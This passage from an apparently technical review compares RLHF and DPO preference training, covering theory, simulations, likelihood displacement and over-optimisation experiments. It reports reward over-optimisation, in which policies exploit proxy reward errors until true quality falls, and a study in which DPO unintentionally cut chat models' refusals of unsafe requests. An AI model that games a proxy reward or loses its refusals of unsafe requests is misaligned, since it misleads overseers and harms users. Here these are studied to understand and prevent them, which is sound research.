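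The hypothesis also claims that neural networks need fewer examples to find a simple function than a complicated one, even when they are large enough to express both. If so, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward that fits the labels. The second stage finds the optimal policy for that reward, which may be complicated, but finding it takes more computation rather than more labels. DPO has to choose among all policies, including those that are optimal only for complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the labels and choosing only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided the network can express all of those policies. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction without learning the reward first.

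This would resolve the puzzle without contradicting the data-processing inequality, because a tendency towards simple rewards comes from the network and its training, not from the labels. That tendency helps when people's preferences are simple, but it could make the reward model less accurate when they are complicated.

The researchers offer an experiment with reward models of different sizes as evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They had a policy write up to 25 summaries and kept the one the reward model scored highest. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion chose about as well as one with 6.9 billion, but making the policy larger improved the results.

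### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues consider five other reasons for the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues had favoured the idea that fresh answers are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reject this because the labels on those answers come from a reward model trained on the old ones. They accept that poor control of drift contributes, as the coverage theorems suggest. But their online and offline runs used the same form of control, and other researchers had found that adding a penalty on fresh answers to DPO did not fully close the gap.

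Extra answers might also make the best policy easier to find even if they contain no new information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier without changing its solution. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

The gap between online and offline DPO might arise because reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons included summaries from many models, so the researchers tested this by replacing them with a narrower set, in which the fine-tuned model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose the winners. The gap persisted, with offline DPO scoring 56.8% and online DPO starting from that policy scoring 65.2%. However, online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model scored only 58.8%, so having a reward model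 added just 2 points until a better policy wrote the answers. One round of training may have fallen well short of the optimal policy for that reward model, but the result suggests that it matters which model writes the answers, and the simplicity hypothesis does not explain why.

Swamy and colleagues could not reject the idea that explicit reward models generalise better. With 1.4 billion parameters, the explicit reward model had a likelihood of 0.593 on held-out comparisons, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward and 0.567 for a reward built from the policy's log-probabilities without the reference model. They think this difference needs explaining, since all three started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same data. Their hypothesis is that the two rewards built from token probabilities do worse because they have to capture a more complicated function.

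### Tasks where the gap should disappear

If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In one experiment, the model wrote summaries of only two words, which leaves little to plan. GPT-4o supplied the training summaries and labels and made the final judgements. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and online DPO raised it to 23.2%. This gap of 1.3 points is much smaller than the gap of almost 10 points on full summaries. But there are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset of the same size covers them better, and the coverage theorems would also predict a smaller gap.

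In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary written by a person. The models were not given the reference summaries. An accurate reward model would have to memorise them, and a model that had memorised them could just as easily write them out. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358. This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence, because a reward model without the reference summary can't score answers accurately, and training against inaccurate scores would bring little benefit under any of the explanations.

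The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly. When Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, online DPO stayed 10 to 12 points ahead at every size. They suggest that summarisation needs far more comparisons than their dataset contained. If they are right, the experiment did not test the prediction.

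### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute the related argument that implicit rewards are less accurate because the same network must learn both to recognise correct answers and to write them. Their Theorem 1 shows that the network can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. An implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while the policy's total probability of answering correctly rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

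For example, if the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, with δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The policy would then answer correctly only about once in 45,000 attempts, even though its implicit reward would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. The optimal RLHF policy for a reward that is 1 higher on correct answers is one such policy, so RLHF with the same β would be no better at producing correct answers.

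Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check, but computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can always find one. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on pairs consisting of a valid cycle and an invalid ordering of the same points. On new examples, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%, but the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a valid cycle. In other settings, implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit ones, which the researchers attribute to a reliance on particular tokens rather than on meaning.

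This rules out a simple version of the generation-verification argument, but not necessarily the one about Q-functions. When correct answers are extremely rare, almost every opening leads to failure, so the values of the openings barely differ. The policy can leave the early tokens almost unchanged and needs to recognise a cycle only when it is nearly complete. In a summary, the opening words affect how good the result can be, so a DPO policy has more to learn. The cycle experiment can't show how much harder that makes its task.

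### Limited policies and limited reward models

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, asked what happens when a network cannot represent what it is supposed to learn. A reward class, meaning the set of rewards that a reward model can express, is adequate in their sense if it contains the true reward. A policy class is adequate if it contains the optimal policy. Their results for unlimited data and exact optimisation depend on which classes are adequate:

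| Policy class | Reward class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Too weak | Adequate | RLHF is at least as good |
| Adequate | Too weak | DPO is at least as good |
| Too weak | Too weak, but equivalent to the policy class | RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
| Too weak | Too weak, and larger or smaller than the policy class | Either can win |

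An example with three answers explains most of the table. The first two are good, with a reward of 1, and the third is bad, with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy divides nearly all its probability between the two good answers, and its average reward minus the drift penalty is 0.96.

Suppose the network is so limited that the bad answer's probability is always the geometric mean of the two good answers' probabilities. It then cannot make both good answers likely and the bad one rare. DPO fits the policy to all the comparisons at once. Those between the first good answer and the bad one push the policy towards the first, and those between the second and the bad one push it just as hard towards the second. The two effects cancel, so the policy stays at one third for each answer and its value is 0.67. RLHF learns the true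 reward and then directly maximises the objective that measures success, over the policies the network can express. The best of these gives one of the good answers almost every time, which reduces variety but makes the bad answer very rare, and its value is 0.89.

The reverse happens if the policy can take any form but the reward model must give the bad answer the average score of the two good ones. The best such reward model gives all three answers the same score. RLHF therefore keeps the policy at the reference model and stays at 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96.

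When the reward and policy classes are both too weak, one method can beat the other by accident. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward model can express only one reward, which wrongly favours the first of two equally good answers. RLHF still achieves a higher value than DPO (0.73 against 0.67), because favouring either good answer makes the bad one rarer under this limited policy.

Online DPO can do better than both RLHF and offline DPO because it trains on comparisons between answers that the policy currently gives. Suppose the network is still limited, but β = 1 and the rewards of the three answers are now 24, 12 and 0. Comparisons between the second and third answers then push the policy away from the first answer, which is the best. Solving the example shows that offline DPO and RLHF both compromise, giving the best answer about 59% of the time. In online DPO, the second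 answer soon becomes rare, so these comparisons seldom arise, and the policy comes to give the best answer about 87% of the time, the most the example allows.

In the theory, online DPO also receives new labels that follow people's true preferences, while RLHF keeps a reward model fitted to the old data. The new labels do not always help. With the limited policy and two equally good answers, Shi and colleagues found numerically that online DPO ends at the same inferior policy as offline DPO.

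### How many comparisons each method needs

With limited data, a method can fall short even when its network is adequate. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) derived bounds for simple models in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They assumed a reward that is linear in d_R known features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features. With n comparisons, the error from limited data is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where β is the weight of the drift penalty. The penalty also lowers the reward that both methods reach, and this loss grows with β. Setting β in proportion to √(d_P/n) balances DPO's two errors and makes its bound of order √(d_P/n).

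The comparison then depends on whether the policy needs more features than the reward. If it needs 100 times as many, DPO's bound is 10 times as large as RLHF's. If both need the same number, RLHF has no advantage, and for a fixed β DPO's data error shrinks faster as n grows. Nika and colleagues also found that when the true reward is not linear in the features, RLHF has an extra error that more data does not remove, whereas a suitable β can make DPO's extra error shrink as the data grow. This agrees with the case of a weak reward class.

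Shi and colleagues showed that DPO can need more data even when both models have the same number of features, d. In their task, an answer has two tokens. The first token's direct contribution to the reward depends on only k of its d features, with k much smaller than d, and the second token's contribution depends on a single feature. A reward model therefore needs only k non-zero weights for the first token. Training can find them efficiently by penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most of the weights to zero.

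When a DPO policy chooses the first token, it must also take into account how good the likely second tokens are. The researchers designed the features so that this value depends on all d features. Almost all of the policy's correct weights are therefore non-zero, and the sparsity of the reward no longer helps. The researchers measured error as the average squared mistake in the reward gap between the two answers in each training pair. This error is at least of order d/n for DPO and at most of order √(k log d / n) for reward learning.

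With d = 10,000 and k = 10, and leaving out the constants, which the theorem does not specify, the two expressions come to:

| Number of comparisons (n) | DPO, at least | Reward learning, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.068 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

Reward learning has a large advantage when comparisons are scarce. The advantage disappears at about a million comparisons, and beyond that the theorem does not show that either method is better. A reward model fitted without the penalty also has an error of order d/n, so at worst it would do about as well as DPO.

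The consequences for the final policy are less clear. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF falls short of the optimal policy by at most order (k log d / n)^(1/4), and DPO by at least order d/n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. If we ignore these factors too, then with 20,000 comparisons RLHF's upper bound is 0.26 and DPO's lower bound is 0.50, so RLHF's policy would be better. With 100,000 comparisons the bounds are 0.17 and 0.10, and we can't tell from them which policy is better.

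The construction is also very specific. Every training answer repeats the same token twice, and both methods are given the correct weights for the second token. The lower bound for DPO assumes that all d weights for the first token are unknown. But here a learner could calculate the value of the likely second tokens from the reference model and the known weights. A modified DPO that subtracted this value could use the same penalty and also exploit the sparsity. The theorem shows how mixing the reward with the reference model's behaviour can hide a simple structure, but it does not establish that real preferences have one.

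### The check on GPT-2-Large

Shi and colleagues tested both sets of results on GPT-2-Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which answer is better and which is safer. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as a substitute for the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. When the test called for an adequate reward model, they gave RLHF the harmlessness scorer itself.

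RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weakened, which the researchers attribute to a particularly poor reward model. These results match the theory, but the design made some of them likely, since RLHF had a perfect reward in the first case and a deliberately damaged one in the other two.

Their test of data needs is closer to ordinary practice. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same fine-tuned checkpoint on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, and all the models ranked at least 85% of their training pairs correctly. The explicit reward's advantage over DPO's implicit reward grew as the number of comparisons fell, for both "better" and "safer" labels. This supports the claim that explicit rewards need less data, but not the claim that sparsity is the reason.

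### What a shared architecture implies

Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same architecture, so the reward class is less likely than it once was to be much weaker than the policy class. Shi and colleagues note that in 2022 OpenAI trained a policy with 175 billion parameters using a reward model with only 6 billion.

The reward and policy classes can differ even when they share an architecture. An explicit reward model processes the whole answer before scoring it. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and the network computes each term without access to later tokens. Any reward can be written as such a sum, but the terms may be too complicated for a network of a given size. Shi and colleagues conclude that, at equal size, the policy is more likely than the reward model to be inadequate. The case that favours RLHF, where only the policy class is too weak, is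 therefore more plausible than the case where only the reward class is, although nobody has shown that large current models are too small in this sense.

Limited data are a safer assumption than limited networks, because human comparisons are expensive. Whether rewards are simple probably depends on the task. A reward for brief or polite answers may be simple, but judging a factual claim can take as much knowledge as making it. Like the coverage theorems, these results assume that RLHF finds the optimal policy for its reward.

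Swamy and colleagues predict that the advantage of online training will grow on tasks that require planning far ahead, such as conversations with many turns or work by software agents. Early choices in such tasks affect many later ones, so the Q-function becomes more complicated while the final result may remain easy to check. Their experiments used short summaries and did not test this prediction.

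## Where training moves probability: simulations and measurements

The theorems describe the policies each method can end with, but not how training reaches them. Simulations with a small number of answers let researchers watch which ones gain probability, including those that nobody compared. Similar measurements on language models show that even the preferred answers often become less likely during DPO, along with the rejected ones, so the probability must be going to answers outside the data.

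### An unseen best answer

The earlier example with three levels of clarity simplifies one by Song and colleagues, which has two features. The reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the data compare only the first two.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| True reward | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
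| Policy after training, β = 10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

These rewards come from weights of 1 on the first feature and 10 on the second. Both the preprint and the published version reverse the weights, which would make the third answer the worst and contradict the paper's conclusion that the best answer gains probability.

People prefer the second answer to the first 98.9% of the time, because its reward is 4.5 higher. As in the clarity example, a linear rule extends this gap to the third answer, which nobody compared. The features change by (−½, +½) from the first answer to the second and by the same amount from the second to the third, so the third must score 4.5 above the second. RLHF and DPO both make each answer 1.57 times as likely as the one before.

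The second answer wins almost every comparison and still becomes slightly less likely. Under the linear rule, its probability is the geometric mean of the other two, so it is highest at the uniform starting point, where it equals one third, and any move away from that point lowers it. A fall in the preferred answer's probability therefore does not by itself mean that training has failed.

Suppose that the third answer is terrible, with a true reward of −10 that its features do not reveal. The comparisons stay the same, so both methods still produce the same policy, which gives the terrible answer 49% of the time. The average true reward falls from −1.2 under the reference model to −3.0 under the trained policy. The best policy would give that answer only 11% of the time. RLHF would sample it often during training, but that would not help because the reward model would give it the highest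 score every time.

### Related and unrelated answers

Song and colleagues ran a larger version of the favourable case, with 100 answers described by 16 random features. They drew 10,000 comparisons from the first 50 answers, which together varied along all 16 features, and kept the best answer out of the data. During training, the preferred answers became less likely on average under both DPO and RLHF, and the unseen best answer became more likely.

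They then removed the shared features, using 500 unrelated answers with random rewards between −10 and 10. The 10,000 comparisons covered only half of these answers. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half above its starting value of about 0.002. Nothing in the data distinguished good unseen answers from bad ones, so this increase could not reflect quality. The researchers report no RLHF run for this case.

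It is less clear why the unseen answers gained at all. Suppose each answer has its own logit, the number that a softmax turns into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the total. Each DPO step raises one seen logit, lowers another by the same amount, and leaves the unseen logits alone. From a uniform start, the exponentials of the raised logits grow by more than those of the lowered ones shrink, so the total grows and the unseen half should lose probability. The paper's printed formula for its policies in the linear simulation omits the exponential. Without it, the unseen half would gain, as reported. The gain may therefore be due more to this way of writing down a policy than to DPO in general.

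Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. The networks received only the identity of each prompt, with no description that would make one prompt resemble another. The preference data covered only some of the prompt-answer pairs. In one case DPO raised the probability of an uncovered, suboptimal answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the optimal policy. The researchers credit this to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. This fits the coverage theorems, where RLHF's advantage also comes from control of drift.

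### Adding new answers and new prompts

Li and colleagues separated the effect of new answers from that of new prompts. They used contextual bandits, problems where a policy sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward. In their linear task, the prompt was a number between 0 and 1, there were four possible answers, and each method had only 20 comparisons. In a second task, the prompt was a list of 50 numbers, there were ten possible answers and 50 comparisons, and both the policy and the reward model were small neural networks.

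The table gives each method's average shortfall in true reward from the best policy, over ten runs without the best and the worst.

| Task | DPO | RLHF, prompts from the comparisons | RLHF, ten times as many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features for policy and reward | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

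Extra prompts helped most in the neural task, where RLHF reduced the shortfall to 0.197 with only twice as many prompts as comparisons. The reward network took a prompt and an answer and gave a score, while the policy network took only the prompt and gave ten probabilities. The two could therefore generalise differently to new prompts, and training on those prompts aligned the policy with the reward model. In the linear task with different features, plots of the policies show DPO close to the optimum near the prompts in its data and further from it elsewhere. This task also combines an adequate reward model with a policy that is too weak for it, a case where Shi and colleagues' theory favours RLHF.

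The first row is harder to interpret because, with the same features and a uniform reference model, the two methods have exactly the same optimal policy, and extra prompts don't change it. The reward model ranked only 60% to 80% of its training pairs correctly, so the data were noisy enough for that optimum to be finite and unique. The small differences in this row must then come from training that stopped short of the optimum. Li and colleagues take them as evidence that new data help even when the policy and the reward model share good features. The advantage could still matter in practice, since real training also stops short, but it is different from better generalisation.

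These tasks also make RLHF easier in one way. With only four or ten possible answers, the program can calculate the policy's average reward exactly, so it doesn't have to find rare answers by sampling.

### Why a preferred answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so lowering the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 10 reduces the loss exactly as much as raising the preferred answer's by 5 and leaving the rejected answer's unchanged. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell over the whole held-out test set.

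*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that some fall in the log-probability of preferred answers is unavoidable. Over answers drawn from the reference model, the average of log(π / π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), the KL divergence with its two models swapped and its sign reversed, so it can't be positive. If the preferred answers are distributed like the reference model's own answers, as they might be after fine-tuning on them, their average log-probability has to fall whenever the policy changes.

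Song and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic, because developers more often sample both answers in a pair from the reference model. In that case the average over all the answers must fall, but the average for the preferred answers can still rise if the average for the rejected ones falls further. The argument also concerns fresh samples, but a network can always memorise the particular answers it trains on. The argument uses nothing specific to DPO, so it applies equally to RLHF.

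Training can lower the probability of a preferred answer because answers share parameters in a real network, so a DPO step on one pair changes the probabilities of all of them. If every answer had its own logit, the step would always make the preferred answer in that pair more likely.

### From "No" to "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in preferred answers' probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

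To rule out complicated causes, the researchers trained on a single prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts and show the largest drop during training.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
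|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The shift in the first row is harmless because the model still agrees. In the other rows, the two tokens in the pair have similar meanings, and part of the probability moves to tokens with the opposite meaning.

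A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and stores another list for each token, the token's unembedding. A token's logit, the score used to compute its probability, is the inner product of the two. To widen the gap between the preferred and rejected tokens, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred unembedding minus the rejected one. Razin and colleagues prove that every other token then gains or loses according to how well its own unembedding lines up with that difference.

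Suppose, to simplify, that each token's unembedding is a single number, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of their difference, which is +1, and this favours "Yes" most. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", a move of 2 changes them to 0.13, 0.86 and 0.001. Training has strengthened the preference for "No" over "Never", as the label requires, but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

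This is the same calculation as in Song and colleagues' example, where the direction (−½, +½) lowers the first answer's logit, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third. In their example, the unseen answer was the best one. A reward model linear on the scale from "Never" to "Yes" would make the same mistake as DPO, since it would also have to score "Yes" highest.

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings matter too. Razin and colleagues' centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score adds up the hidden embeddings along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. The theory predicts that pairs with a higher score will cause more displacement. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in two preference datasets by score, took groups of 512 from five points in each ranking, and trained a model on each group.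 On one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made preferred answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so the similarity that matters is between the network's representations of the answers.

### Models that stopped refusing

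A single-token experiment differs greatly from ordinary use, so Razin and colleagues also tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers ranked refusals above non-refusals, used a separate reward model to break ties, and then ran DPO on the resulting pairs.

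| Share of unsafe training prompts refused | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set. None of the training pairs ranked a harmful answer above a refusal. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers in the pair were refusals. Training on the difference between two refusals lowered the probability of refusing, as with "No" and "Never".

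Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred answers also prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less. Training on a set of human-labelled pairs from many different models caused no displacement.

The experiment is deliberately narrow. Razin and colleagues note that developers have successfully used DPO to improve general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign for that use. But the experiment does show that DPO can extrapolate in a badly wrong direction, even on prompts in the training data.

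### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another mechanism, which depends on how unlikely the rejected answer already is. When training lowers the log-probability of a token, it raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token gets the biggest boost. Here is one such step, with a step size of 1:

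| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The rejected token had almost no probability to lose, so most of the 0.10 that the most likely token gained came from the two tokens that training was not trying to change. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove it for simple classifiers and expect it to be strongest when the rejected answer is very unlikely and the distribution is already concentrated on a few options, as it usually is in a pretrained language model.

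When both answers to a prompt are one token long, the step that raises the preferred token and the step that lowers the rejected one have opposite effects on all the other logits, so these effects cancel. The squeezing effect therefore can't explain the "No" and "Never" results. Longer answers soon diverge, so the two steps act on different next-token distributions and their effects no longer cancel.

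To look for the effect in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with up to 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 comparisons and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected answers. All of these kinds of answer became less likely during DPO. The probability of the preferred answer's paraphrases fell more slowly than that of the rejected answer's paraphrases. Neither kind of paraphrase was in the data, so the preference did spread to similar answers.

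The exception was a sequence made by taking the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers had raised their log-probability from −130 to −90. Each token in the sequence was chosen to follow the preferred answer, not the tokens chosen before it, so the model would not write this text itself. But the result shows the model becoming more confident in whatever it already favoured, good or bad. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why models sometimes repeat themselves after DPO.

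If the theory is right, making the rejected answers more likely before DPO should reduce the damage. The researchers tested this by first fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on preferred answers, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After both models had four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%, respectively.

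### Later findings on rejected answers

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing account and uses it to explain why DPO often works better on answers sampled from the current policy. Such answers are already fairly likely, so lowering their probability does less harm to other answers. The refusal experiment suggests this benefit is limited, since its pairs came from the models themselves. Two answers from the same model are also more likely to resemble each other, and resemblance drives displacement in Razin and colleagues' theory.

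Other researchers have tried to weaken the push against rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that handle both images and text, and traces it to rejected answers that the model already recognised as bad. DPO gives pairs with such answers less weight, but often still too much. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and reduces it with an optimiser that avoids those directions.

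Removing the push against rejected answers altogether could be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the part of each DPO update that raises the probability of the preferred answer from the part that lowers the probability of the rejected one. On data unlike the training set, lowering the rejected answer's probability hindered the model's improvement early in training but helped it later. The paper suggests that this may be one reason DPO generalises better than fine-tuning on good answers alone.

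Whether training favours an unseen answer for good reasons depends on which of the network's internal features that answer shares with the compared answers. The simulations suggest that this is as true of an explicit reward model as of a DPO policy. The language-model experiments did not include RLHF, so they leave open whether it would have avoided the loss of refusals. It might have, because some of the pairs compared a refusal with a harmful answer. A reward model could have learned from those pairs to give harmful answers low scores, and RLHF would have applied those scores as soon as the policy began to produce such answers, whereas offline DPO had no step that checked what the policy was producing.

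## Experiments with a simulated judge

When training moves probability to answers that nobody compared, someone has to judge those answers to tell whether the change is good. People can do this for one finished model, but to follow quality through many training runs they would have to compare many thousands of new answers. A cheaper design uses a large model as the judge, both to label the training data and to grade the trained policies. Researchers define true quality as whatever this judge prefers, so they can measure it at any point in training.

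In these experiments, online and offline training both make answers worse if they go on long enough, but answer quality peaks higher with online training. Researchers disagree about whether data coverage explains the difference.

### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human labellers, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained much smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels and used PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a reward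 model of limited size to capture, and the difference in size imitates this.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. This pattern is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues argue that random errors in the proxy cannot fully explain the fall. Under simple assumptions, such errors would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's score but would not make it fall. A fall requires the proxy to become less reliable on answers unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons, the proxy might learn that longer is always better, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers after this had stopped helping.

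The gold scores followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

gold score = d × (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The score peaks when log d = a/b − 1. With made-up values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and by about 400 nats the policy is no better than when it started. Larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, so their peaks were later and higher. The size of the policy mattered less: a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller one.

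In the coverage theorems, RLHF's guarantee comes from the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved along the curve without changing the gold score at any given KL divergence. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. PPO also limits each update, which slows drift even without a penalty. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between it and the gold score, so the researchers set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

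A simulated judge makes the problem easier in some ways. Its labels in this experiment had no noise, whereas people often disagree. The judge and the proxies were also networks of the same kind, so they may have made similar mistakes. Because the judge defines quality, the experiment cannot reveal cases where labels differ from what people want.

### The same loss on fresh and stored answers

Tang and colleagues adapted this design to compare online and offline training. They used four public datasets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For each dataset, they trained a judge with 11 billion parameters on the human labels, then used it to relabel all the pairs.

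In the offline runs, the researchers trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, they first used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model of the same size. The policy then wrote two new answers to each prompt, and the proxy chose the better one. The offline policy therefore learned from the judge's own labels, while the online policy learned only from the proxy's approximations of them.

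Both kinds of run used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. Write g for the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers:

g = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

The IPO loss for one pair is (βg − ½)². The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but the IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1, and rises again beyond that. (The paper's main text prints the target gap as β/2. The version here follows its appendix and agrees with its statement that a larger β means stronger regularisation.)

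The researchers chose IPO over PPO because PPO is designed for fresh samples and has no obvious offline version. Using IPO keeps the loss the same in both arms, but the online arm is then not RLHF in the usual sense. The proxy also takes both answers as input together instead of scoring each separately, which may make it more accurate than an ordinary reward model.

The judge compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the judge's own labels. Quality was the share of these comparisons that the policy won. On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, for both online and offline policies. Online policies were generally better than offline ones at the same KL divergence, and their best results were higher on every dataset. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot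 Arena.

Tuning does not explain this result, because Tang and colleagues used one fixed group of settings for the online runs but tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs and pooled the results. However, they evaluated every policy on prompts from the training set, so the experiment tests only new answers to familiar prompts.

### Training offline on the online run's answers

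Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations. The first, coverage, was that an online run may do better simply because its policy generates more varied answers as it changes.

To test this, they saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run (32 pairs per step for 4,000 steps), along with the proxy's labels. They then trained a new policy offline on these pairs in their original order. This almost exactly reproduced the online run, because the starting model, the loss and the data were the same. However, losing just one or two batches could make the runs diverge sharply.

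They then shuffled the pairs, keeping the prompts, answers and labels the same, so that the order no longer followed the policy's development. Offline training on the shuffled pairs was little better than on the original dataset and much worse than online training. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped once the order was mixed enough. So the answers should come from the current policy or one close to it.

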